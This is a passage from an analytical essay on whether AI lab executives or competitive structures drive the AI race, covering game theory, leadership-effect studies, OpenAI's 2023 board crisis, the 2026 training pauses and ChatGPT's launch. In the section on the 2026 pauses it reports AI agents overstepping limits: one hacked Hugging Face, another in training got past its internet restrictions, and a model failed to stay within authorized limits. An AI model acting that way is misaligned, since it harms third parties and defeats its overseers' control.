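The result is an assurance game, and with these figures restraint is the better choice if the chance that a rival will hold back is more than one in three. The argument depends on the last change, which adds the benefits of cooperation and raises the score for shared restraint to 5. Without it, shared restraint and racing alone both score 3, and racing is still a point better against a rival who races, so a country would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint was even as good as racing. A skeptic who thinks cooperation with China would fail has no reason to accept the 5. Dung and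 Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures, but the skeptic disputes that order.

They also argue that countries influence their rivals. A country that races may convince its rival that it must race too, or that an agreement is impossible. They think there was no true race to AGI in 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers published many frontier models for anyone to download. They don't say what a country should do if it knows its rival will race no matter what, because they think no country is in that position.

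All of this is reasoning about incentives, with no example of a speech or policy that caused a rival to speed up. It would also be hard to separate the effect of what an American executive says about China from the effect of the models his company releases. The argument is better at showing that race talk could be harmful than at showing how much of the present race such talk caused.

### Why the leaders did it

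In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, they ask why people would build such an AI if it would kill them too. Game theory is part of their answer. An engineer may think the world is probably doomed whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the money and attention in the meantime. But they believe this explanation is overdone and that other causes matter more for most people at the labs.

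One is that the field has become used to extreme risk. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. They note that structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bridge failing seriously over fifty years. Even the bottom of Amodei's range is ten thousand times that. They compare AI researchers to the anesthetists who accepted 1 to 10 deaths per 10,000 patients for more than two decades, before better monitoring cut the rate about a hundredfold.

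Optimism is another explanation for why AI executives race. People who start companies tend to overestimate their chances, and an appealing idea for making AI safe can distract them from the engineering problems that remain. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders never fully believed their own warnings. Before he founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone who was really picturing his friends' deaths would say that.

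They then describe who became a lab leader. Some people in 2015 thought that controlling a superhuman AI would be very difficult, and "None of them founded OpenAI." The founders had found a way to convince themselves that things would be fine. This resembles the structural claim that investors and boards weed out cautious leaders, but here cautious people never seek the job. If this account is right, replacing one enthusiastic founder with another would change little, while a leader from outside that group might act quite differently.

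Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers now cite China as a reason for racing, but didn't when OpenAI began. The emails support this for Altman's first proposal, which names Google as the rival. This suggests that competition with China can't explain the decision to start racing, though the newer reason may still be sincere, because China's AI industry also grew in those years.

Much of the rest is guesswork about what other people privately believe, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, although they did speak to many of the leaders early on. They also have a position to defend, because they had been warning about the technology for years. Still, they don't think the people in charge are unusually reckless. They argue that ambitious people have always talked themselves into dangerous projects, but that failure would do far more damage this time.

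### People and not forces

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, drew a much harsher conclusion in an online discussion in 2025. Soares had called for more courage in speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. Miller agreed, but said that technical warnings weren't enough and that people who believed them should also condemn the "flesh-and-blood people" who lead the AI industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it.

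He began his argument with the claim that people morally judge other people, and not only actions, forces such as Moloch, or bad outcomes in game theory. A parent who sees someone threatening her children denounces that person and calls for help. If campaigners say that AI companies are risking everyone's children but won't criticize the people responsible, he argued, the public will conclude that they don't mean it.

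Miller attributed the silence to social ties. Many people who worry about AI have friends, housemates or old classmates at the labs, and see them as members of the same community. He wanted to end the protection these ties gave by stigmatizing and ostracizing people in the industry. He also spoke of punishment, but he relied mainly on shame rather than criminal penalties. He thought those who came to regret their work could redeem themselves by leaving, telling the public what they had seen, and joining the opposition.

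This argument is about how to campaign, and only indirectly about what caused the race. If people naturally blame individuals, a campaign that names individuals may well get more attention. But the same habit could also lead people to blame a chief executive for something any successor would have done. Miller needs the history of decisions like Altman's to show that the leaders deserve the stigma.

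One participant in the discussion supported moral condemnation but wanted to direct it at acts rather than people. He cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who are tormenting him. His wife, Beruriah, points out that the verse he relies on asks for sins to cease, not sinners. By the same reasoning, a critic can tell a researcher that his work is evil without calling him an evil person. The personal accusation makes it harder for the researcher to change his mind gradually or to keep talking to the critic. The participant was still willing to call several well-known figures evil.

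Another worried about making a mistake, since he couldn't easily withdraw an accusation of evil after helping to ostracize the accused. He also thought many people at the labs were doing something terrible that they would not have done in other circumstances. That is close to a structural explanation, but he offered it as a judgment of their characters, and he still supported stigmatizing work at the companies.

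When the first participant objected that Miller was polarizing the debate, he answered, "Yes, I am." He said that people worried about AI had spent a decade on polite persuasion and that some had joined the labs to improve them from within, but the technology had still advanced faster than the safety work. He also rejected the idea that good people were merely caught up in a bad system. In his view, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were paying employees so much that they ignored their own doubts, which made the wrong "very individual, and very specific".

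An OpenAI alignment researcher, one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatize, then joined the discussion and said he doubted that stigma would work. He said he had chosen the job because he took the risks seriously, and that he was open to talking with people who disagreed with him. But the discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and the researcher had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust. Such comparisons made him less willing to engage with the people making them. He added that radicals often delay the causes they support, even when later generations decide they were right.

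His reply is good evidence about how he would react, and perhaps about how some of his colleagues would, but it is weaker evidence about the strategy as a whole. A stigma might deter a graduate choosing between job offers even if it didn't sway anyone already at a lab. It might also drive out the employees who worry most about safety and leave the labs to people who don't care about the stigma.

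## How much freedom AI executives have

Blaming Altman or Amodei for the race makes the most sense if someone else in the same job would have run the lab differently. We can't observe how the last ten years would have gone with another person in charge of OpenAI. But countries and ordinary companies often change leaders, and researchers have tried to measure how much difference that makes.

### Leaders who died in office

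Countries often replace a leader because the economy is in trouble, so a recovery under the successor may have little to do with him. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have political causes, and were left with 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with its average in the five years after.

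On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a death, as one would expect if some of the leaders had been good for the economy and others bad. But the changes were larger than usual, with a variance 31% higher than normal for those countries. From this, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above the average (better than about five leaders in six) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When they shifted the dates of the deaths back five or six years as a check, they found nothing unusual. In Mozambique, one of their more dramatic cases, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

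They detected the effect only in autocracies, where one standard deviation made a difference of 2.1 points a year. It was strongest where the ruler faced no legislature or political parties. They found no effect in democracies, but there were so few deaths that they could easily have missed a modest one.

By analogy, a lab's head should matter more when nobody inside the company can overrule him. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him. Hassabis runs one part of Alphabet and has a boss. But Jones and Olken measured limits from inside a country. Rivals also limit the head of a lab because they can take his customers within months, whereas most citizens stay in a badly governed country.

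Jones and Olken point out that their test will detect no effect if each leader resembles the last, even when leaders have great power. This matters for AI because boards and investors may always choose ambitious people to run frontier labs. Replacing one with another would then change little, but that wouldn't show that a cautious person in the job would be powerless.

### Managers who changed companies

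In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for personal differences among senior managers by tracking just over 500 who had each spent at least three years at one large American company and then at least three at another. If a company buys more businesses than usual while a certain manager is there, and his next company does the same, the habit may be his own.

The measured differences between managers were large. The average company made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile lowered that number by about 0.5, and one at the 75th percentile raised it by about 0.4. Research spending and debt also varied with the manager.

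However, Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have measured managers' causal effect, because companies don't hire managers at random. A board that wants its company to expand may choose someone known for expanding companies. Companies mostly changed course after the new manager arrived, which suggests that he was responsible, but a board could also have waited for him before carrying out its own plan. An AI lab's investors might likewise pick a fast-moving chief executive because they want speed, and his style would then partly reflect what they wanted.

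A more serious challenge came later from Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), who repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and mostly got weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, the made-up careers produced patterns about as strong as the real ones. The method may therefore be finding styles that don't exist, although they also allow that real styles may be too complex to show up in financial statements. The same doubt applies to *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, in which Schoar, Yeung and Zuo also tracked managers between companies and found that a company's exposure to market-wide risk varied with the manager.

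### Skill or luck

Management scholars also estimate a "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company profits associated with who the chief executive is, after accounting for the year, the industry and the company. Most estimates are near 15%, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017).

Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the measured effect of chief executives on company profits was luck. He kept the real list of companies and chief executives but replaced their profits with random numbers, a test he describes again in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017). Chief executives can't influence random numbers, so the measured effect should have been zero. It averaged 13.3% of the variation, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could be clearly distinguished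 from chance.

When chief executives serve only a few years, luck can look like good leadership. If a thousand people each toss a coin four times, about sixty will get four heads. Anyone who judges talent by each person's average will wrongly credit those sixty with skill, and will make the same mistake about a chief executive who has four lucky years.

Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza had used the wrong statistic, R-squared. It can't fall when a researcher adds a variable, and this kind of model adds one for every chief executive. They repeated his test on a similar sample, correcting for the number of variables, and then used a multilevel model, which is designed for data with executives grouped by company and companies grouped by industry.

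| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original test | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| The same test, repeated | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Corrected for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza replied that the choice of method doesn't restore the evidence for the effect. His original random numbers had been independent from year to year. Under what he considers more realistic assumptions about how chance affects a company, he found the influence of chief executives almost indistinguishable from luck.

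The estimates range from almost nothing to about a fifth, but they concern profits, which are the wrong outcome for this dispute. A chief executive who holds back a dangerous model for six months has changed the AI race even if the company's profits end up the same. The studies also cover only people whom companies hired, so they can't show what a lab would do under the sort of person who never gets the job.

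### Five days at OpenAI

Emmett Shear, who had publicly called for much slower AI development, was chief executive of OpenAI for about three days in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, stood in over the weekend. The board then hired Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Two months earlier, he had written that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, it should move at one or two.

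He never had a chance to try it. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. By the night of Tuesday the 21st, Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Formally, the board held all the power. It could dismiss the chief executive, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. But Microsoft supplied the money and the computers, and its job offer made the employees' threat to quit believable. The staff had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and worry about the share sale were both reasons to make the threat, so it is unclear from the threat alone which mattered more.

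WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode didn't test how staff and investors treat caution. The staff and Microsoft defeated a board that had removed a leader they liked without explaining itself well. They protected Altman more than they constrained him. He returned with more freedom from his directors than he had before, and he might have been able to use some of it to act more cautiously.

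### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down, at least in part, after an accident in July 2026. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and that about 700 other agents followed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

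Anthropic had also had incidents with its own systems, which Amodei described as less severe, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice, for several weeks.

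OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run. It then said it would suspend all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

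Shelving a model that is nearly ready for sale costs a lab more than postponing a training run, because customers can buy from a rival in the meantime. OpenAI shelved such a model without waiting for Anthropic or Google to promise to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves labs no freedom.

The companies also made different decisions about going public, despite being in much the same market. On 12 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would put off its listing until 2027 because of safety concerns, while Anthropic was still preparing to list. This suggests that the people in charge matter, but the companies' circumstances also differed. WVIA reported that more than 15 US states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a company facing that many inquiries might have postponed a listing under any chief executive.

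### What Amodei would do alone

The one step that Anthropic took by itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they can watch how the lab handles safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that the evaluators could report incidents and examine models during training. Their reports might embarrass a lab into slowing down, but the commitment doesn't itself limit how fast Anthropic develops AI.

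The steps Amodei proposes for limiting speed require other people's cooperation. He wants labs in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and on how fast they may advance. He then wants agreements with authoritarian governments. He expects a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest to agree on, testing models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors to be the hardest.

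A lab that slows down alone risks losing its lead, but Anthropic was unusually well placed to take that risk. Karpf pointed out that it was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team can take more precautions the further ahead it is. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged that Anthropic and OpenAI together dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. On that view, Amodei needed OpenAI to follow him much more than he needed China to, and OpenAI had publicly agreed with him the same day.

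Governments gave him less help. Alberto reported that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions make an international agreement less likely, but they don't stop an American company from training its next model more slowly.

### Executives who say they are free

Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman complained at a conference in San Francisco about companies that say they will "only be responsible if other companies are responsible". He named nobody, but the description fits the conditional parts of Amodei's plan. Financial Express reported that he also disputed the idea that commercial and national pressures were steering the companies. He wrote on X that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Huamani reported, and he said OpenAI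 didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Altman's statement that competition can't justify recklessness is a shift from 2015, when he thought nobody could stop AI and wanted to build it before Google did. It is weak evidence about how free he is, since a chief executive facing state investigations has a strong reason to sound in control. He also promised only modest pacing, in which progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could have been because safety checks take time and money. Still, the statement will make it harder for him to use competition as an excuse later.

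In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, citing his own company's delay of a model as he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument at the San Francisco conference. He called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" and told companies to run as fast as they could but to pause if a product was unsafe or the company was out of control. Huang profits when labs buy more chips, so he has a financial interest in telling them to run fast. But he and Zuckerberg both assumed that one company can stop without the others, which the structural explanation puts in doubt.

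Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could still choose to keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported. That would protect people from a dangerous product but do much less about agents that escape during training, as OpenAI's did.

In November, Amodei published his second essay, which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, a lab can give up some revenue or lead to be cautious and still stay at the front. thezvi replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but at other times doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. He also argued that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

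### What would tell the two views apart

The pauses show that the heads of labs have some room to slow down on their own, but not that the person in charge made the difference. Most of the pauses followed an accident or a failed test, and almost any manager would stop work after an accident, if only for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have very different leaders, yet both paused some training that summer after their own systems misbehaved, which someone who believes in structural explanations could have predicted.

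The earlier pauses were also too short to test the fear behind the race. Investors don't move billions of dollars because of a two-week delay, and few researchers change jobs over one. The September suspension had no fixed end, but OpenAI had tied it to a specific failure and planned to resume after fixing it.

A better test would be a lab that slowed down for a year while its rivals kept going, with no recent accident or government order to explain the slowdown. If the structural explanation is right, the lab would lose funding and staff until the chief executive gave up or the board replaced him. If the lab kept its investors and stayed near the front, the other chief executives would have trouble claiming that they had no choice.

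If a leader left for a reason unrelated to the race, such as illness, and the lab's pace changed under a successor with different views about risk, that would also be evidence that the person matters. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so such cases will be rare, and each will have its own complications. Google may have come closest so far to a long, voluntary delay when it kept its chatbots from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

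## Whether the launch of ChatGPT sped up the race

By the autumn of 2022, Google had spent more than a year testing a chatbot called LaMDA without opening it fully to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within months most large technology companies were building or buying something similar. People who blame individuals for the race often cite this launch because rivals changed course soon after one company's decision. People who prefer a structural explanation reply that someone else was about to release a similar chatbot anyway.

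### Altman's decision

OpenAI usually made decisions by consensus, according to *The man who unleashed AI on an unsuspecting Silicon Valley* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), but Altman called the release of ChatGPT a rare "contentious unilateral decision" and said he had pushed for it when other people didn't really want to do it. By his account, the staff asked whether the model was good enough and whether anyone wanted to chat with it. He overruled these doubts about the product, and he didn't mention anyone warning him about a race.

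Altman argued that people would be better prepared for AI if they could use it while it was still early and imperfect. He may also have worried about a competitor. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's executives had heard rumors of a chatbot in development at Anthropic. If those rumors influenced the timing, fear of a rival helped cause the launch that critics treat as the start of the race.

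Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to be very popular. Hao and Warzel wrote that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Quartz (2025) reported that it had a million users in five days and wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally started an arms race". MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million users by January.

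OpenAI failed to predict the effect of ChatGPT's launch, so Altman can hardly have intended it. But he knew about it by February 2023, when he joined Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to announce a new version of the Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. His actions after the launch are therefore better evidence that he was willing to race than the launch itself.

### How rivals responded

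Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. That year it also merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Fortune (2026) attributed the merger to the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT.

Hao writes in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's research division, proposed a similar plan after OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020. He urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them.

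Demis Hassabis had also been urging restraint. A few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He then became head of the merged group, whose job included catching up with OpenAI.

Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and put its technology into Bing and Office. Nadella openly wanted Google to respond. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "I want people to know that we made them dance." This remark makes it hard for him to claim that he was only reacting to rivals. However, ChatGPT doesn't explain all of Microsoft's investment. The company had first put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, before the launch, that the two were in advanced talks about more.

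After GPT-3, researchers at Meta asked for more resources for large language models but did not get them. Hao reports that ChatGPT made Zuckerberg regret this, and that he then committed the company's full resources to the technology. She describes a similar change in China, where Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu had treated large models as one research project among many. Chinese companies and investors began to fund the models heavily once ChatGPT showed that customers would pay.

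These accounts agree on the order of events, but the order would be the same if the launch had merely come first in a year when several companies were about to act anyway. More persuasive evidence that the launch sped up the race comes from inside Google and Meta, where people had proposed the change earlier without success.

By 2025 OpenAI was on the defensive. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, noted that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and couldn't afford to slow down. Altman had more choice about releasing ChatGPT in 2022 than about answering Google three years later.

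### Google's unreleased chatbot

In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that in a different world the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He explained that Google's version still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported that he also cited the greater risk to Google's reputation. He said that when ChatGPT succeeded, he knew "the window had shifted".

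If Pichai is right, ChatGPT made little difference to when Google released a chatbot. Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which fits his "a few months down the line". ChatGPT's launch may have affected Bard's quality more than its date, by pushing Google to release it before fixing its problems. But Pichai had a reason to say that Google had nearly been ready, since the alternative was to admit that it had missed a market built on its own research. He cited no release date that Google had planned before November 2022.

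In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* reported a widespread view that Google and Meta had internal tools at least as good as ChatGPT and were holding them back for fear of giving offense or being sued. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary". Large companies had learned to be careful from episodes such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly prompted into making racist statements in 2016.

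Two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific questions. Meta withdrew it after three days because scholars complained that it produced unreliable information. ChatGPT also made things up, but the public loved it. So a company could release a capable model without setting off a boom, which makes it harder to assume that the next chatbot would have set one off if OpenAI had waited.

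### The case that it would have happened anyway

Several other chatbots existed by late 2022. DeepMind described one called Sparrow in September. Character.AI, a startup founded by former Google researchers who had worked on LaMDA, opened its service to the public the same month. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring and kept it for research.

The method of improving language models by making them larger was public too. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers published scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its developer adds data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). GPT-3 showed what this could achieve. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a model trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Google's leaders may have been slow to build products, but they were already paying to train larger models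 before ChatGPT launched.

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, some other startup might have released a similar chatbot before Google did. A startup has less reputation to lose than Google, so it has more reason to release early. Something similar happened with AI image generators in 2022. OpenAI sold Dall-E 2 with some protections against abuse, and Axios described how a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, then drew attention away from it with a similar product that had far fewer limits.

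Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until early 2021, made the best-known argument of this kind. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they rate highly. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, and some of his colleagues in AI safety accused him of speeding up the race. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

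In the discussion that followed, he argued that ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. People would have noticed "sooner or later", he wrote, probably by the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on this view the launch of ChatGPT brought the boom forward by less than four months. He still thought it reasonable to consider the release a really destructive decision.

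Christiano's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the wait of nearly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed that the launch wasn't bound to happen when it did. No other lab except Anthropic had built a comparable RLHF system, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a great deal in the meantime. He also attributed the disagreement to temperament, saying he was more inclined than Habryka to explain events by fundamentals rather than chance.

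### Hao's case against inevitability

Hao disputes the larger claim that somebody would have spent enormous sums on scaling language models even without OpenAI. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however talented, could have raised $1 billion, let alone $10 billion, for a technology whose form and use nobody could describe in advance. She concluded that the same was true in Silicon Valley. In her account, other companies and investors committed unlimited money only after ChatGPT, and OpenAI did so first because of its billionaire founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

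Google is her best example, because it had more money than OpenAI and employed the researchers who invented the transformer (the design behind modern language models), but still held back. This is hard to explain by structure alone. If competition and profit were enough to make a company bet everything on scale, Google should have done so before OpenAI, a nonprofit founded to oppose it.

PaLM shows that Google was willing to pay for very large models before ChatGPT, even if it didn't reorganize the whole company around them. PaLM may have been a response to GPT-3, which would support Hao's view of OpenAI's influence but weaken the claim that ChatGPT was the turning point. Her evidence also covers only what investors did up to 2022. Computing power was getting cheaper and published results were improving, so a billion-dollar investment that looked absurd in 2019 might have looked sensible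 to someone else by 2025.

Hao's argument is mostly about what would have happened without OpenAI, which had spent years scaling its GPT models before ChatGPT. If Altman had listened to his staff and waited for GPT-4, almost all the conditions she describes would still have been in place, including the money, the model and the ambition. She could be right that OpenAI changed history even if the decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 sped up the race by only a few months.

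### What the trends show

If the launch sped up research, the computation that labs use to train their best models should have started growing faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that this computation grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024, and one growth rate fits the periods before and after ChatGPT reasonably well. GPT-4, the dominant model of 2023, was not a result of ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

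The compute series can rule out a large, immediate change in the growth rate, but it can't detect a small jump. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows by about 13% a month, so if ChatGPT moved the whole trend forward by one month, each later model would use about 13% more compute. A four-month shift would add about 65%. Leading models released in the same year often differ by more than that. Eighteen months is also a short time to raise money, order chips and build data centers.

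A steady trend doesn't prove that the launch was unimportant, either. In a separate study, Epoch estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a $100 million training run becomes a $1 billion run in under three years. Without a popular product, investors might have stopped paying for such runs, and the trend would have flattened. So ChatGPT could have made AI advance faster than it otherwise would have, even if the trend shows no visible change.

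Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so part of the increase was money that investors moved from other kinds of AI. Alphabet reported capital spending of about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024. Those totals include offices and ordinary data centers, but they suggest that Google's code red affected its products well before its budget.

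The pace of releases changed fastest. Bard, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 all reached the public within four months of ChatGPT, though OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4 when ChatGPT launched. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. Her concern about releases can be justified even if ChatGPT's launch did not lead anyone to train a more capable model sooner.

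### How much time the launch cost

Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Habryka first treated the launch as worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and set Microsoft and Google against each other. Christiano called this unreasonable until Habryka explained that the $10 billion was 2% to 5% of what he was counting as total AI investment for 2023, $200 billion to $500 billion including big companies' internal spending.

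Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Including other effects, he put the total harm from the launch at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI spending, since more of it would go directly to building human-level AI, and he allowed for a small chance that the launch had made the race much worse.

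These estimates rest on other guesses, and both men presented them tentatively. Changing one number makes a large difference. Another participant thought that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion in 2023. The $10 billion would then be 20% of the total, and if the effect grew in proportion, Christiano's conversion would give 8 to 10 weeks instead of one or two. Christiano was also judging work he had contributed to, although his estimate of the launch's effect was separate from his defense of RLHF.

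Their figures are for the arrival of powerful AI, whereas Pichai's "few months" concerns the release of one product, so the two can't be compared directly. Releasing a chatbot three months early doesn't bring every later breakthrough forward by three months, and whether it brings any forward depends largely on what attracts investors. If they need time to get excited, raise funds and build, an early launch starts that process sooner. If they respond mainly to what the best model can do, GPT-4 would have attracted much of the same money the following spring.

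Delaying the launch might have had downsides too. Christiano argued that when people underestimate AI for longer, progress slows for a while and then speeds up abruptly once they discover their mistake. ChatGPT also drew governments' attention to AI. Italy temporarily banned it in March 2023, and regulators in several countries began examining OpenAI's technology. If the launch had been delayed by a few weeks in 2022, few politicians would have been thinking about AI during that time.

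Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors than about timing. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading labs, and thought regulation would be much harder to pass once both had committed themselves. Another participant replied that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A permanent increase in the number of competitors would be more serious than a delay of a few weeks, and neither estimate does much to measure that increase.

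### Why one launch can't settle it

It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT's launch sped up the race, because researchers can't compare dozens of similar launches the way they could compare dozens of leaders' deaths in office. The launch also coincided with other changes that would have encouraged investment anyway, including Microsoft's talks with OpenAI and the completion of GPT-4. Any estimate of ChatGPT's effect depends on an assumption about what Google, Character.AI or Anthropic would have done without it.

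The companies' internal records may contain better evidence. A Google schedule from October 2022 with a release date for LaMDA would show how long the company intended to wait. Minutes of Microsoft's meetings could show whether its $10 billion investment in OpenAI depended on ChatGPT's success.

On the public evidence, Altman's decision to launch ChatGPT very probably made rivals release products sooner and with less care, and it helped move a great deal of money into generative AI. It probably had a smaller effect on the underlying research, plausibly speeding it up by weeks or a few months, because the next model already existed and others knew the method. These effects are enough to reject the claim that executives only ever follow the pace of the race, but they don't show that Altman's decision caused the race. If Hao is right, the choices that mattered most came earlier, when OpenAI's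 leaders decided to put so much of their money into scale.

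## Whether the founding of Anthropic sped up the race

Some of the people behind OpenAI's bet on scale later founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives, and in 2021 they started the company, which they said would put safety first. Within a few years it was one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

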